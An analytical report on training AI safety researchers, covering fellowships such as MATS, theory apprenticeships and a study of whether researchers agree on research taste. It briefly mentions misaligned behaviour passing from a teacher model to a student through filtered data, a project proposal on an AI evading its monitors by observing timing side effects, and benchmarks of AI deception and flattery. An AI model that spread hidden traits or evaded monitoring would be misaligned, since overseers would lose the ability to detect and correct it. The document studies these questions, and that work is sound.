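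Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a similar programme. Its fellows work on empirical questions for four months, with about $15,000 a month for computing. They don't need a doctorate or previous experience in machine learning. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship, and over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full time. Kidd thought the programme accepted about 2 per cent of applicants.

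One of the fellows' projects found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated number sequences, and a "student" model trained on them developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the data were carefully filtered, but only when the teacher and student had started from the same base model. The project shows that some newcomers can contribute to real findings within months if they have good supervision.

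It is less clear how much fellows learn about choosing a problem. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows pick one and shape it with them. MATS has used the same arrangement in its largest group, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere presented projects and fellows had about a week to try some out. This is a sensible way to get a paper finished in three or four months, but the mentor has already made most of the judgements that require research taste before the fellow starts. Some MATS mentors, though, leave the choice of project largely to the fellow.

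Fellows have career reasons to choose safe projects. One MATS mentor has written that a visible project does more for a fellow's career than time spent thinking, even when mentors want fellows to think. For a recent cohort, he picked people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, with no visible output.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. He asked what kinds of people they needed and what stopped them from hiring.

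The main obstacle to hiring at technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even where there was money for new posts, each senior researcher could supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision fell. Organisations therefore looked for people who needed hardly any supervision, usually experienced researchers who could set their own direction and be useful immediately. A few large organisations, by contrast, clearly had room for more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

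Employers gave more weight to their own or a colleague's experience of working with a candidate than to interviews, credentials or even publications, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. Professors' references were of little use because professors routinely call their students brilliant. Fellowships help by letting a known researcher watch somebody work for months. Part of what a fellow gains is therefore a credible reference, which a funder could provide much more cheaply than an apprenticeship. But relying on such experience makes it easy to overlook able people without connections to the field.

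Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the hardest to cultivate. He includes in it the ability to set priorities without constant guidance. Some employers told him that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from somebody who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce little research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A month may be enough to find out whether somebody can do the work, but taste takes longer to observe and presumably even longer to acquire.

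He found something similar in policy work, although he did fewer interviews there. Much of what people need to know about how governments operate is tacit, and they learn it through placements and mentors.

These findings fit the people account well, but the evidence has several weaknesses. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it raises money by arguing that the field lacks trained people. Teichman's article gives his impressions of the interviews, mostly without reporting how many people said what, and ends with an appeal for donations. Managers may also find it easier to blame a shortage of good candidates than their own reluctance to train anyone.

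Two of the findings are more credible because they go against MATS's interests. One is the complaint that three months is too short, and the other is that employers expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Senior engineers already got much more out of AI tools than junior engineers did, because they could recognise and reject badly designed code that juniors often accepted.

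### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts researchers and the people who work with them into three types, based on earlier interviews with 31 research leaders and hiring managers in 2024. In Kidd's description, Connectors start new lines of research by linking theoretical arguments about AI safety to experiments. His examples include Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Iterators push an existing line of research forward. Kidd insists that they need strong research taste as well as engineering skill, and names Nanda as one. Amplifiers manage people and projects so that a research team can keep functioning as it grows.

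Most of the demand is for Iterators. Kidd said hardly anyone hires Connectors, partly because the good ones are already well known and often run their own organisations. Yet most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because they thought AI would do more of the day-to-day experimental work. Teichman thinks training people who can set research agendas may already be worth more to the field than training more people to work on existing agendas.

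These views can be reconciled. According to Teichman, most organisations start with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everybody else iterates on it. If a typical group has one Connector and 15 Iterators, there will be many more vacancies for Iterators, even though none of those jobs would exist without the Connector. The number of vacancies is therefore a poor guide to which type a funder should try to produce, especially in alignment theory, where a shortage of new ideas would not show up as advertised jobs.

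The forecasts are shaky. Kidd, drawing on many of the same contacts, told Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought after within a year or two. When a reader asked whether the predictions from 2024 had come true, Teichman replied that nobody at MATS had formally checked, though he thought they had been right in direction. One critic of MATS also doubts that the categories correspond to anything important.

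A funder would most like to know whether Iterators become Connectors. If they do, empirical training is the first stage of producing research leaders, and the only question is how long the later stages take. Kidd has said that many technical mentors think people can learn research taste on the job. The same critic agreed that this is often true, but added that most of the mentors he thinks are doing good research do not necessarily know what matters most for the field. If he is right, a fellow can learn excellent taste in experiments from such a mentor without getting better at judging which alignment problems are worth solving.

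Automation could make this worse. Employers expect junior jobs to become scarcer, which would leave fewer places for people to learn on the job. An employer has little reason to keep junior posts open for training, because a rival can hire the person once they are trained. A foundation does not have that problem, so paying for junior posts that employers no longer find worthwhile might be a good use of its money.

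### Trainees, mentors, managers or jobs

Plenty of people want to be trained. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field. It reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete technical research fellowships in 2026, and that many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Some still leave places unfilled.

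The field cannot easily absorb that many fellows. Kidd cites an estimate that it grows by about 25 per cent a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40 to 70 per cent. If there are 3,000 researchers, growth of 25 per cent would create 750 posts in a year, and departures would open some more. If 80 per cent of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows found work in AI safety, they would fill 1,600 to 2,000 posts. These numbers are rough, and the fellowship total counts some people more than once because applicants often do a less competitive programme before a more competitive one. Even so, most programmes seem unlikely to place their fellows as successfully as MATS does, unless the field is growing much faster than Kidd's figure.

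Jobs are scarce for beginners, but lack of money does not seem to be the main reason. Hiring managers tell Kidd that they have the money and the need to hire, but that applicants fall below their bar. Kidd explained that each new person in a fast-growing team has to justify the extra management and should soon be able to manage others. Some managers at OpenAI were already responsible for 10 to 20 people, and one at Anthropic had 18. The shortage of junior jobs is thus largely a shortage of supervisors, as Teichman also found.

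That makes it surprising how quickly MATS has found mentors. The table uses its own figures for three cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS described the first of these cohorts in a retrospective. In the two and a half years between that cohort and the summer 2026 cohort, the number of mentors rose fivefold while the number of fellows less than doubled. MATS called its summer 2024 selection of mentors the broadest in its history, and by 2026 it had more than twice as many mentors. The imaginary field in the mentor-growth model would have needed about 16 years to grow that much.

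MATS did this mostly by recruiting people who were already researchers, so it did not have to wait for novices to mature. It has also become more selective. In the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd reported that MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27 per cent of those who applied for winter 2026. If MATS rejected most of the others because they would have been poor mentors, good mentors are scarce, but if it lacked places for more fellows or did not want their research topics, the field has mentors to spare. Kidd did not say how many were rejected for each reason.

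The fivefold rise probably overstates how much mentoring has increased. Mentors in the pooled group often supervise a project together, and some play only a small part. Mentoring someone for an hour a week over ten weeks is also much less work than managing an employee, which may be why employers still report a shortage. There is no obvious limit on how many people one mentor can help over time. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows and, according to MATS, is keen to take on more.

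Research managers can take over some of a mentor's work, and they may not need a researcher's training. One research manager at MATS was previously a software engineer and productivity coach. Another spent seven years as a data analyst for a baseball team and changed careers in 2025, after taking introductory courses in AI safety. In a MATS survey of mentors from the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median mentor reported getting 10 per cent more done thanks to research managers. This self-reported gain is modest, but it required no new mentors. Zurek lists research managers among the hardest senior posts to fill, and she too thinks that they need not be great researchers. If so, the field could probably fill more of these posts by recruiting from other professions.

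The organisers of the Generator Residency, a new three-month programme, argue that the field should worry less about researchers, because extra ones now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top tenth, and there is a greater shortage of generalists, who found organisations, run programmes, recruit staff, make grants and support senior leaders. The organisers count about seven fellowships for generalists, with around 300 places in 2026, and more than 20 research fellowships. They report that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, whereas a generalist post may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the basic requirements.

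They based this on about 30 conversations with senior people in the field and two years of running training programmes, but they were also advertising a programme to fix the problem. They claimed only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more. Zurek's review partly supports them. She cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, which leaves good proposals unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. Kidd likewise says that a shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits the field's growth, though he too has a conflict of interest, which he declares, as a field-builder himself.

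Some of the scarcity may come from looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that there were hardly any pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. When one reader questioned this, she said such people exist but are hard to find, partly because their job titles probably don't mention field-building. Another reader objected that the environmental, labour and social justice movements had been building fields for decades. The organisers of the residency also believe that motivated junior people can learn this work fairly quickly.

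For deciding what to fund early, how long a shortage would take to fix, even with funding, matters more than how severe it is today. A field might be desperately short of programme managers but able to fix that within 18 months of being funded, while a milder shortage of people who can lead a research programme might take six years to fix. A funder should then spend on managers when they are needed, but would have to start on research leaders now. None of these sources measures how long it takes to train either.

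### What the alumni figures can show

By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had written more than 150 papers. It reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that about 10 per cent have co-founded a start-up in the area. In a more careful statement, MATS gives these figures for people who finished before 2025. The 80 per cent includes grant-funded independent researchers as well as people with permanent jobs.

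An alumni survey shows how uncertain such figures can be. In 2024, 72 of the roughly 157 alumni of the first four MATS programmes (46 per cent) responded to a survey. Of these, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 per cent, or about 56 people. The share among all alumni would be 36 per cent if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment and 90 per cent if all of them did. The true share is probably well inside that range, but 78 per cent may be too high because people with good news are more likely to answer a survey.

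A bigger problem is selection. MATS accepts about one in 14 people who complete an application, so its fellows, like the students of eminent professors, were likely to do well anyway. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that people who arrive with more research experience do much better, and he advises many applicants to stay at university and finish a doctorate. MATS is partly placing people trained by universities. About 15 per cent of its fellows already have a doctorate, and the median fellow is 27.

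Fellows also value parts of the programme other than mentoring. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 38 per cent told MATS that mentorship was the most valuable part, while the other 62 per cent chose something else or had no favourite. This does not show that mentoring taught them little, but a funder can provide more funding, colleagues and contacts without waiting for anybody to learn to mentor.

MATS could get much better evidence at little cost by comparing, for each mentor, the last few people accepted with the first few turned down, who should have been almost equally promising. If the accepted fellows were much more likely to be leading research five years later, the programme probably made the difference. Some of those turned down will have joined other fellowships, so the comparison would show how much MATS helps compared with the alternatives, rather than with no training.

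Growth may also have changed the kind of person MATS trains. A commenter on Kidd's post thought that the typical participant had become worse with each recent cohort, and that half of participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that test scores, job placements and mentors' ratings had all improved, and that he believed the commenter was noticing a shift from theoretical mentors to empirical ones. He accepted that a smaller share of fellows now had a strong Connector disposition, but thought the number of such fellows had grown along with the programme. A participant in both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had dipped slightly. He remembered more people in the fourth who had impressed him, but also more who were very incompetent.

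Both sides could be right, since they value different skills. Mentors' ratings will rise if more mentors want good experimenters and MATS gets better at finding such people. Higher ratings would then suggest a better supply of Iterators, but would be almost no evidence about the supply of people who can lead conceptual work. Another commenter accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the hardest technical problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, both of whom he thought did important research, and that a committee of experts had helped make a difficult decision. Even if the decision was correct, a programme that selects mentors by committee will tend to train people in whatever the committee currently thinks is promising.

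Training people in general skills also carries a risk that does not show up in the alumni figures. A third commenter had spent part of 2018 to 2020 helping at recruitment workshops for alignment research. His clearest effect on any participant was on someone with no previous interest in AI safety, who left another career a few months later to make AI more capable at OpenAI. He still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

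### From fellow to mentor

The people account depends above all on how many trainees go on to train others, and MATS has not published that number. It names one clear case, Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who has since been a mentor and who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. If 15 per cent of trainees become mentors, as assumed in the mentor-growth model, 446 alumni would include 67 mentors, two-thirds as many as MATS had in summer 2026. Some alumni will be supervising people elsewhere, and many finished too recently to have had the chance.

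The 10 per cent of alumni who have co-founded start-ups are the nearest available substitute, because founders normally supervise staff. It is a poor substitute, since a founder may spend most of the day raising money and other alumni may be training juniors inside large companies.

Hobbhahn's case is hard to interpret. MATS quotes him saying that Apollo would almost certainly not have happened without the programme. But Kidd puts him in a small class of exceptional people for whom the programme's main job is to get out of the way. Both statements can be true if what he needed was time, money and introductions. In that case, one of the best examples of a fellow who became a mentor would show that MATS selected and supported him well, but would give little evidence that a mentor passed skill on to him.

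Mentors may also learn to mentor mostly by doing it. MATS counts improving its mentors' supervision among its aims, and mentors in its winter 2023–24 survey often named the experience as a benefit. Kidd recalls recruiting one mentor who had few papers and little mentoring experience, and he now considers that person one of the most effective mentors in the field. If such cases are common, the last part of the training cycle can overlap with useful work, and a funder could shorten the cycle by asking promising researchers to take a first trainee much earlier than they would at a university.

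## Reports from attempts to train alignment theorists

Attempts to train alignment theorists have been much smaller than the empirical fellowships, often with one organiser and a handful of learners. Most of the evidence comes from the organisers' own blog posts. Some of these posts admit failure, which makes them more credible than an alumni page, but hardly any organiser seems to have followed the trainees for more than a few months.

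### Wentworth's apprentice

John Wentworth, an independent alignment theorist, took on an apprentice in 2021. In *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), he argued that problems nobody understands yet are similar across fields, so people can train for them in general. He reasoned that a lack of specialised knowledge could not be the obstacle, because specialists would then already be making progress.

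He also thought that training would work better than selection. Suppose a theorist needs *n* abilities and one person in ten has each of them. If the abilities are independent, a recruiter has to test about 10^*n* people to find one who has them all, or 10,000 people for four abilities. Teaching four abilities takes only about four times as long as teaching one, provided that learning one doesn't make the next harder. (These numbers are illustrative, and abilities tend to go together, so the real search would be easier.)

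Wentworth thought many of the skills were tacit, which he called "illegible". His remedy was daily exposure, in which the teacher demonstrates, the learner tries and the teacher responds. But he told a reader that much mentoring only helps people learn faster what they could learn from a textbook or a project, for instance by pointing out a wrong turn early.

Wentworth had planned to choose almost at random among applicants with basic technical skills, because success with an obviously exceptional person would prove little about the method. In the end he took Aysajan, who had posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, asking to be somebody's apprentice. Aysajan taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. They planned to spend a few months on hard problems outside alignment, because Wentworth considered alignment too difficult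 to practise on. He set no measure of success because he expected success to be obvious.

When a reader later asked how it had gone, Wentworth replied that the practice on hard problems had never really got going. He had let Aysajan choose the problems, and now thought he should have assigned them at first and taught problem choice later. He had also covered a lot of technical material before realising that Aysajan lacked the more basic habit of keeping a concrete example in mind while thinking about something abstract. He did not say in the reply what Aysajan went on to do.

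Wentworth's report covers one apprentice, with no outcome measure or comparison group, so it can't show whether apprenticeship works. But he took a long time to see which skill was missing, which suggests that diagnosing a learner may itself be a skill. If mentors acquire that skill by misjudging what their first few trainees need, the training cycle is longer than the time it takes to become a good researcher.

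By summer 2022 Wentworth was training MATS fellows in teams of three. That and the apprenticeship persuaded him that about three people working full time in one room stay much more focused than in other arrangements, with the same amount of his attention. In *MATS Models* (2022) he described exercises for turning some of the illegible skills into procedures. In one, a learner tries to turn an intuition into a mathematical conjecture while a partner keeps asking for physical examples. In Wentworth's example, somebody is planning a party for ten people, and the invitations must all give the same time and place or the party fails. More generally, a system can steer the world into a small set of outcomes only if its actions are consistent with one another. The pair then write this as a statement about probabilities and vary the example to check that whatever can change at the party can also change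 in the formula.

The partner in this exercise needs persistence more than expertise, so if it works, learners can practise part of the skill without a mentor. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, written by a participant, calls the training a very good experience. Wentworth admitted that he had no idea whether the exercises gave people lasting skills.

### Refine

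Adam Shimi ran a more ambitious programme, Refine, at the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* describes the problem Refine was meant to solve: the main way to get feedback on conceptual work was to ask other researchers, and newcomers usually didn't know any.

Shimi wanted Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had moved into field-building, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the programme.

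Shimi thought he had recruited from too narrow a community and had given participants feedback on their ideas before they understood the problem well enough. A commenter pointed out that Refine, unlike MATS, did not match each participant with a mentor. Refine is therefore weak evidence against apprenticeship, but it suggests that talent, time and general feedback are not enough.

He also came to doubt the aim of creating new researchers, arguing that it leaves the hard questions to the next generation. That could be the right choice when there is time for the investment to compound, but he had a plan for tackling the questions himself and decided to pursue it instead.

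A later organiser invited people to spend up to five weeks on the hardest part of alignment. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* reports that 298 people signed up and about 15 took part, after the program got off to a disorganised start, two weeks late. It failed largely for administrative reasons, so it is poor evidence about theory training in particular.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

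The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to train alignment theorists for longer than anyone else. By its own account, MIRI began focusing on agent foundations in 2013, when it also wanted to give the young alignment field outside the institute a good start. It ran a summer programme with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. CFAR's *August Newsletter* describes the programme's fifth year, 2019, when 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers met for 14 days. They tried doing research directly and practised letting their own tastes and confusions guide them some of the time. According to CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019), they also spent several days working on open questions with MIRI staff.

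From 2018 the two organisations ran shorter workshops for computer scientists, which MIRI said lasted five days. Instructors taught participants to separate knowledge they could state and check, such as whether a proof is valid, from tacit judgement, such as which theorems matter. They wanted participants to develop their hunches without mistaking them for established facts.

Two weeks is long enough to spot promising people but far too short for an apprenticeship. Neither organisation seems to have published how many participants became alignment theorists or how many later trained others.

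From 2017 to 2020, MIRI prioritized more engineering-heavy alignment research. It reports scaling back its research ambitions in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy, and it later made policy and communications its main focus. The agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, another member, Abram Demski (2024), wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had been out of work for over a month and had not yet found funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on grant applications and looking for a job.

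MIRI said it made the closure because policy and communications seemed the most promising way to serve its mission, which is a judgement about priorities. It does not appear to have published any conclusion about whether its way of training researchers had worked, so the closure doesn't show whether theorists are hard to train. Its 2026 fellowship, announced by yams, Peter Barnett and colleagues (2025), lasts eight weeks and is in technical governance.

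Some of the people MIRI trained or employed still teach. Demski was a mentor at a theory seminar in 2026. Alex Altair, whom Dovetail lists as a former MIRI fellow and MATS scholar, now leads its agent foundations work. Alignment theory has also lost possible mentors to other work in AI safety. Thomas Larsen trained under Wentworth and then Soares at MATS and continued his work at MIRI, but MATS reports that he left to found a policy organisation and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

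### The programmes of 2026

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a course called the Iliad Intensive. Its 20 one-day modules cover subjects such as learning theory, interpretability and agent foundations. Each day includes about six and a half hours of lectures, exercises, reading and coding. Most students have a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The bar for admission was not very high in April 2026, when Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants. It told one person who had studied calculus and probability as an undergraduate, and had taught themselves some algebra and analysis, that this background would probably have been enough.

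The Iliad Fellowship offers individual research with a mentor. It developed from a six-week residency with PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into alignment. Residents were expected to finish with a research proposal. The fellowship lasts three months, which Iliad thinks is long enough for substantial research. Iliad looks for people who could be doing a doctorate in a mathematical subject, whether or not they are. *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026) describes the mentors as established researchers who connect deep mathematics with empirical machine learning.

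In 2026 Iliad added three more fellowship cohorts, arguing that "timelines are short" and the field should bring people in sooner. Shimi had responded to the same worry by no longer training others and doing research instead. Which response is better depends on whether trainees do useful work before time runs out, and Iliad's first summer fellows finished only in August.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, funded Dovetail's 2026 fellowship. Dovetail (2026) sought applicants, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, who were ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics. It required no other knowledge. Applicants had two interviews and then wrote a project proposal, for which Dovetail paid them £200.

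AFFINE was a month-long residential seminar meant to let people think about the whole alignment problem without having to produce anything. It found that participants didn't believe at first that they had this freedom, and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. There were too few good mentors for a conventional apprenticeship, so participants learned mostly from their peers, using an app to offer one another lessons.

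Iliad also organises the Agent Foundations conference, a meeting of researchers rather than a training course. Iliad planned the third conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with sessions on subjects including decision theory, causality and world models.

| Programme | Length | Participants | Selection | Mentors or teachers | Outcomes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
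| Iliad Intensive | Three or four weeks | 16 in April | Mathematical strength | About 20 people contributed material | Student feedback and course materials |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11 to 14 weeks | No public figure | Mathematical strength | No public figure | None yet |
| Dovetail 2026 | Ten weeks | Four to six planned | Mathematical maturity, interviews and a proposal | Two leaders | None yet |
| AFFINE | One month | 30 | Mostly science and technology backgrounds | 19, some of them temporary | Participants' ratings |
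| Agent Foundations 2026 | Five days | About 35 planned | Application form | Not a training programme | None |

The outcomes column contains little, partly because the programmes are so new, and the results it does contain don't show whether anyone became a better theorist. AFFINE's participants rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, only a month after it ended. Iliad reported that most April students would recommend the course, but that the teaching was uneven and not everyone liked the choice of topics.

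An earlier Dovetail fellowship is better documented. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair says he chose three people from 14 applicants and added one from a previous project. He paid them $25 an hour for about 1,000 hours in total. They wrote four explanations of existing work, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. They wrote no papers because, in his view, there were no results worth a paper yet. The fellows spent most of the three months learning the background, as participants had in his previous project. He extended the fellowship by four months.

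Dovetail now puts the learning period at about six weeks, which would leave four weeks of a ten-week fellowship for research. The shorter estimate may reflect better teaching, different people or just a different guess.

### Feedback, judges and mentors

Altair explained the lack of papers by comparing his fellowship with empirical projects of the same length. An experimenter can form a hypothesis, train a small model to test it and write up the result within three months, even if the result is a surprise. Agent foundations research seemed to him to take longer. He also said that some theorists had managed it in three months, so part of the problem might be his own skill.

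Some empirical work gives feedback in less than a day. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, including deception and a tendency to flatter the user. To compare their automated researchers with humans, they gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for reducing such failures. A learner given the same task could find out that day whether a method had improved the score, but not whether the score measured the right thing.

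Theorists get quick feedback on some mistakes too. A counterexample can disprove a conjecture in minutes, and a colleague or a computer can check a proof. AFFINE's organisers think AI models are now very good at technical mathematics once somebody has specified the problem, which should speed up these checks. It takes longer to find out whether a definition captures the worry that prompted it, and a theorist can spend years proving correct theorems about the wrong definition.

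Iliad's own course materials prompted a dispute of this kind. They included a standard argument that an agent which reliably avoids being exploited by traders must act as if it were maximising a consistent measure of value. For example, if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap, and it will keep paying to return to the option it started with. A reader who had published an objection was surprised to find the argument still there. The objection is that an agent can have no preference between some options and still avoid these losses, for example by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Someone else in the discussion accepted the objection but replied that most real tasks come with a complete ranking of outcomes, such as more profit being better than less.

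The experts in that exchange disagreed about what the mathematics implies for real agents, though none of them had made an algebra mistake. A student who wanted to know whether the lesson was right would have had to choose which expert to believe.

It is also hard to tell who is good at theory. Wentworth found experimenters the easiest people to recruit for alignment work, because a record of machine-learning projects is a decent guide to ability. He thought theoretical skill was the hardest to recognise, especially as aspiring theorists often explain themselves badly. Altair couldn't tell whether he was good at theory himself. He had won funding, attracted trainees and received conference invitations, but he had not produced a result in three years of research, and he had seen others receive the same signs of approval without deserving them.

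There is no good count of theory mentors. AFFINE's 19 and Dovetail's two are few compared with the 100 mentors MATS had in summer 2026, although MATS mentors cover policy as well as technical work and include some theorists. Each theory mentor may also be able to supervise fewer people. Altair let his four fellows choose separate projects and found he couldn't keep up with them all. He also turned down some applicants because they knew too much mathematics for him to help them. Paying for more places with Altair might therefore still leave the strongest mathematicians without a supervisor.

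More attention from a mentor is not always better. Wentworth credits Soares with the view that at most two people can work on turning a theorist's vague idea into rigorous mathematics, and that the second should only help the theorist articulate it. An expert who suggests solutions may replace the newcomer's idea with a more familiar one. AFFINE's organisers similarly worried that a conventional mentor would discourage independence. If they are right, a theorist at this stage needs a good listener, and such people may be far more common than good theorists.

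Trained mathematicians can apparently follow the research problems in alignment theory and begin to work on them after a month or two of background reading, which is much less time than it takes to train a mathematician. Dovetail requires no specialist knowledge beyond mathematical maturity, and a theory stream at MATS requires the level of a strong undergraduate. But Aysajan's doctorate had not given him the habit Wentworth considered most basic, and Refine's participants understood alignment well by the end without producing the new agendas Shimi wanted. The programmes have not yet shown that they can teach mathematicians to choose the next problem.

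### Moving between theory and experiment

The argument for funding theory as training depends on how poorly empirical skill transfers to theory, and the only evidence is a few individual careers. Alex Turner moved from theory to experiment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists $30,000 for his work towards a thesis on "limited agent foundations". By 2023 he was leading an experimental paper on steering a language model by adding to its internal signals. MATS lists that paper among its fellows' work. Christiano has also worked on both theory and experiment.

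David Udell, a MATS fellow and co-author of Turner's experimental paper, moved at least partly from experiments towards theory, and has since announced Iliad's mathematical programmes. But helping to run theory training isn't the same as producing theory, and none of the programmes here points to a leading agent foundations researcher who began purely as an experimenter. That may be because the transfer is difficult, or because experimenters have better-paid work available.

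Wentworth would probably reject the choice between the two kinds of training. He draws on an account of the transistor's invention in which researchers noticed something odd about semiconductors, built a theory, made a device from it, saw it misbehave and revised the theory. Theorists can use experiments to discard bad ideas, and experimenters can use theory to decide where to look. He therefore put a theorist and an experimenter in each of his teams, with a third person to draw out and write up their ideas. Iliad's course also mixes proofs with coding. Combined training might give theorists some of the quick feedback they otherwise lack, but neither Wentworth nor Iliad has compared it with theory training alone.

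### Two explanations for the shortage of mentors

The shortage may mean that the chain of mentorship is easily broken. A single decision at MIRI left an experienced theorist without a salary, and the discussions before it had already taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. Dovetail depends on two people. If theorists like these have skills that haven't been written down, a few more departures could leave nobody to teach them. That would be a strong reason to fund these theorists now, and keeping such a small group going costs little. Altair paid about $24,000 in wages for 1,000 hours of trainee research.

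Alternatively, the field may have few mentors because it has no agreed standards to train people in. Dovetail told its applicants, "No one is an expert in agent foundations." Learning from a master worked for building lasers and using Feynman diagrams because people could check whether the laser fired or the calculations agreed. If alignment theorists can't tell which of them are right, more apprenticeships may only produce more followers for each approach. Funders would then do better to pay for work that could create agreed standards, including experiments that test theoretical claims, before paying for more trainees.

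The evidence so far fits both explanations, but they imply different results for people who learn without a mentor. If mentors pass on real but unwritten skill, their trainees should do clearly better than equally able mathematicians who work through Iliad's published materials alone, even when the judges come from outside the mentors' schools. If the field lacks standards, trainees should mainly resemble their mentors, and judges from different schools should disagree about who did well. Dovetail has already put Iliad's materials on its fellows' reading list. A trial with a few dozen mathematicians would cost little, but no one appears to have run one.

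## Tests of research taste in people and in AI models

Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor, uses "research taste" to cover every decision in a project that has no obvious right answer, from choosing the problem to deciding which odd result to follow up or which experiment would settle a question. He thinks taste is mostly learned, and compares a novice's intuition to an untrained neural network, which needs many examples with known outcomes before its guesses are useful.

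The supply of examples therefore limits how fast anyone can learn. A researcher can often find out within days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months to find out whether the whole project was a good idea. Over four years, someone who finishes two projects a year gets only eight lessons in choosing projects, but perhaps hundreds in designing experiments. Nanda expects judgement about projects to develop last, and advises beginners to rely on a mentor's choices until it does. He also warns that people usually become confident in their ideas well before their intuitions are any good.

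Mentors help people learn research taste faster because they can answer in minutes. Nanda tells trainees to predict what the mentor will say, then restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words until they have it right. This gives the people account a plausible mechanism, in which mentors pass on in conversation what took them years of slow feedback to learn. Nanda also finds that taste often transfers poorly from other fields and can bring bad habits, which is a reason to doubt that experimenters will easily become theorists. His evidence is his own experience of doing and supervising research.

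A trainee who can predict a mentor's judgments has learned that mentor's opinions, which are only worth learning if they are right. If taste is a real skill that a field shares, experienced people who judge the same proposals separately should mostly agree, and the projects they prefer should turn out better. Agreement is much easier to test than how projects turn out.

### Do safety researchers agree?

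In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge proposals that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written for empirical safety projects. The model first worked out questions that could have prompted 93 proposals researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of filtering, the team kept 45 questions with three proposals each. One proposal was to test whether an AI system can evade its monitors more easily if it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

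The judges had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them read each set of three proposals, gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea at the level of a full-time alignment researcher) and stated their confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often each judge preferred the same proposal as the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that judge's discussion.

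| Judge's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Medium | 49 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Strong | 59 per cent | 68 per cent |
| All judgements | 53 per cent | 49 per cent |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. The figures leave out ties, where somebody gave both proposals the same score.

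Baig and colleagues describe the result as a rise in agreement from 53 to 68 per cent, but the 53 per cent covers all judgements and the 68 per cent only the confident ones. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and counting only confident judgements, without discussion, raised it only to 59 per cent. The 68 per cent is also based on only about 60 comparisons, so chance could easily have moved it by 12 points in either direction.

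The 53 per cent figure is a problem for the people account. If experienced researchers working alone agree barely more often than chance, a trainee who learns from one of them may be picking up that researcher's personal preferences. A chain of mentors would then have little shared skill to pass on.

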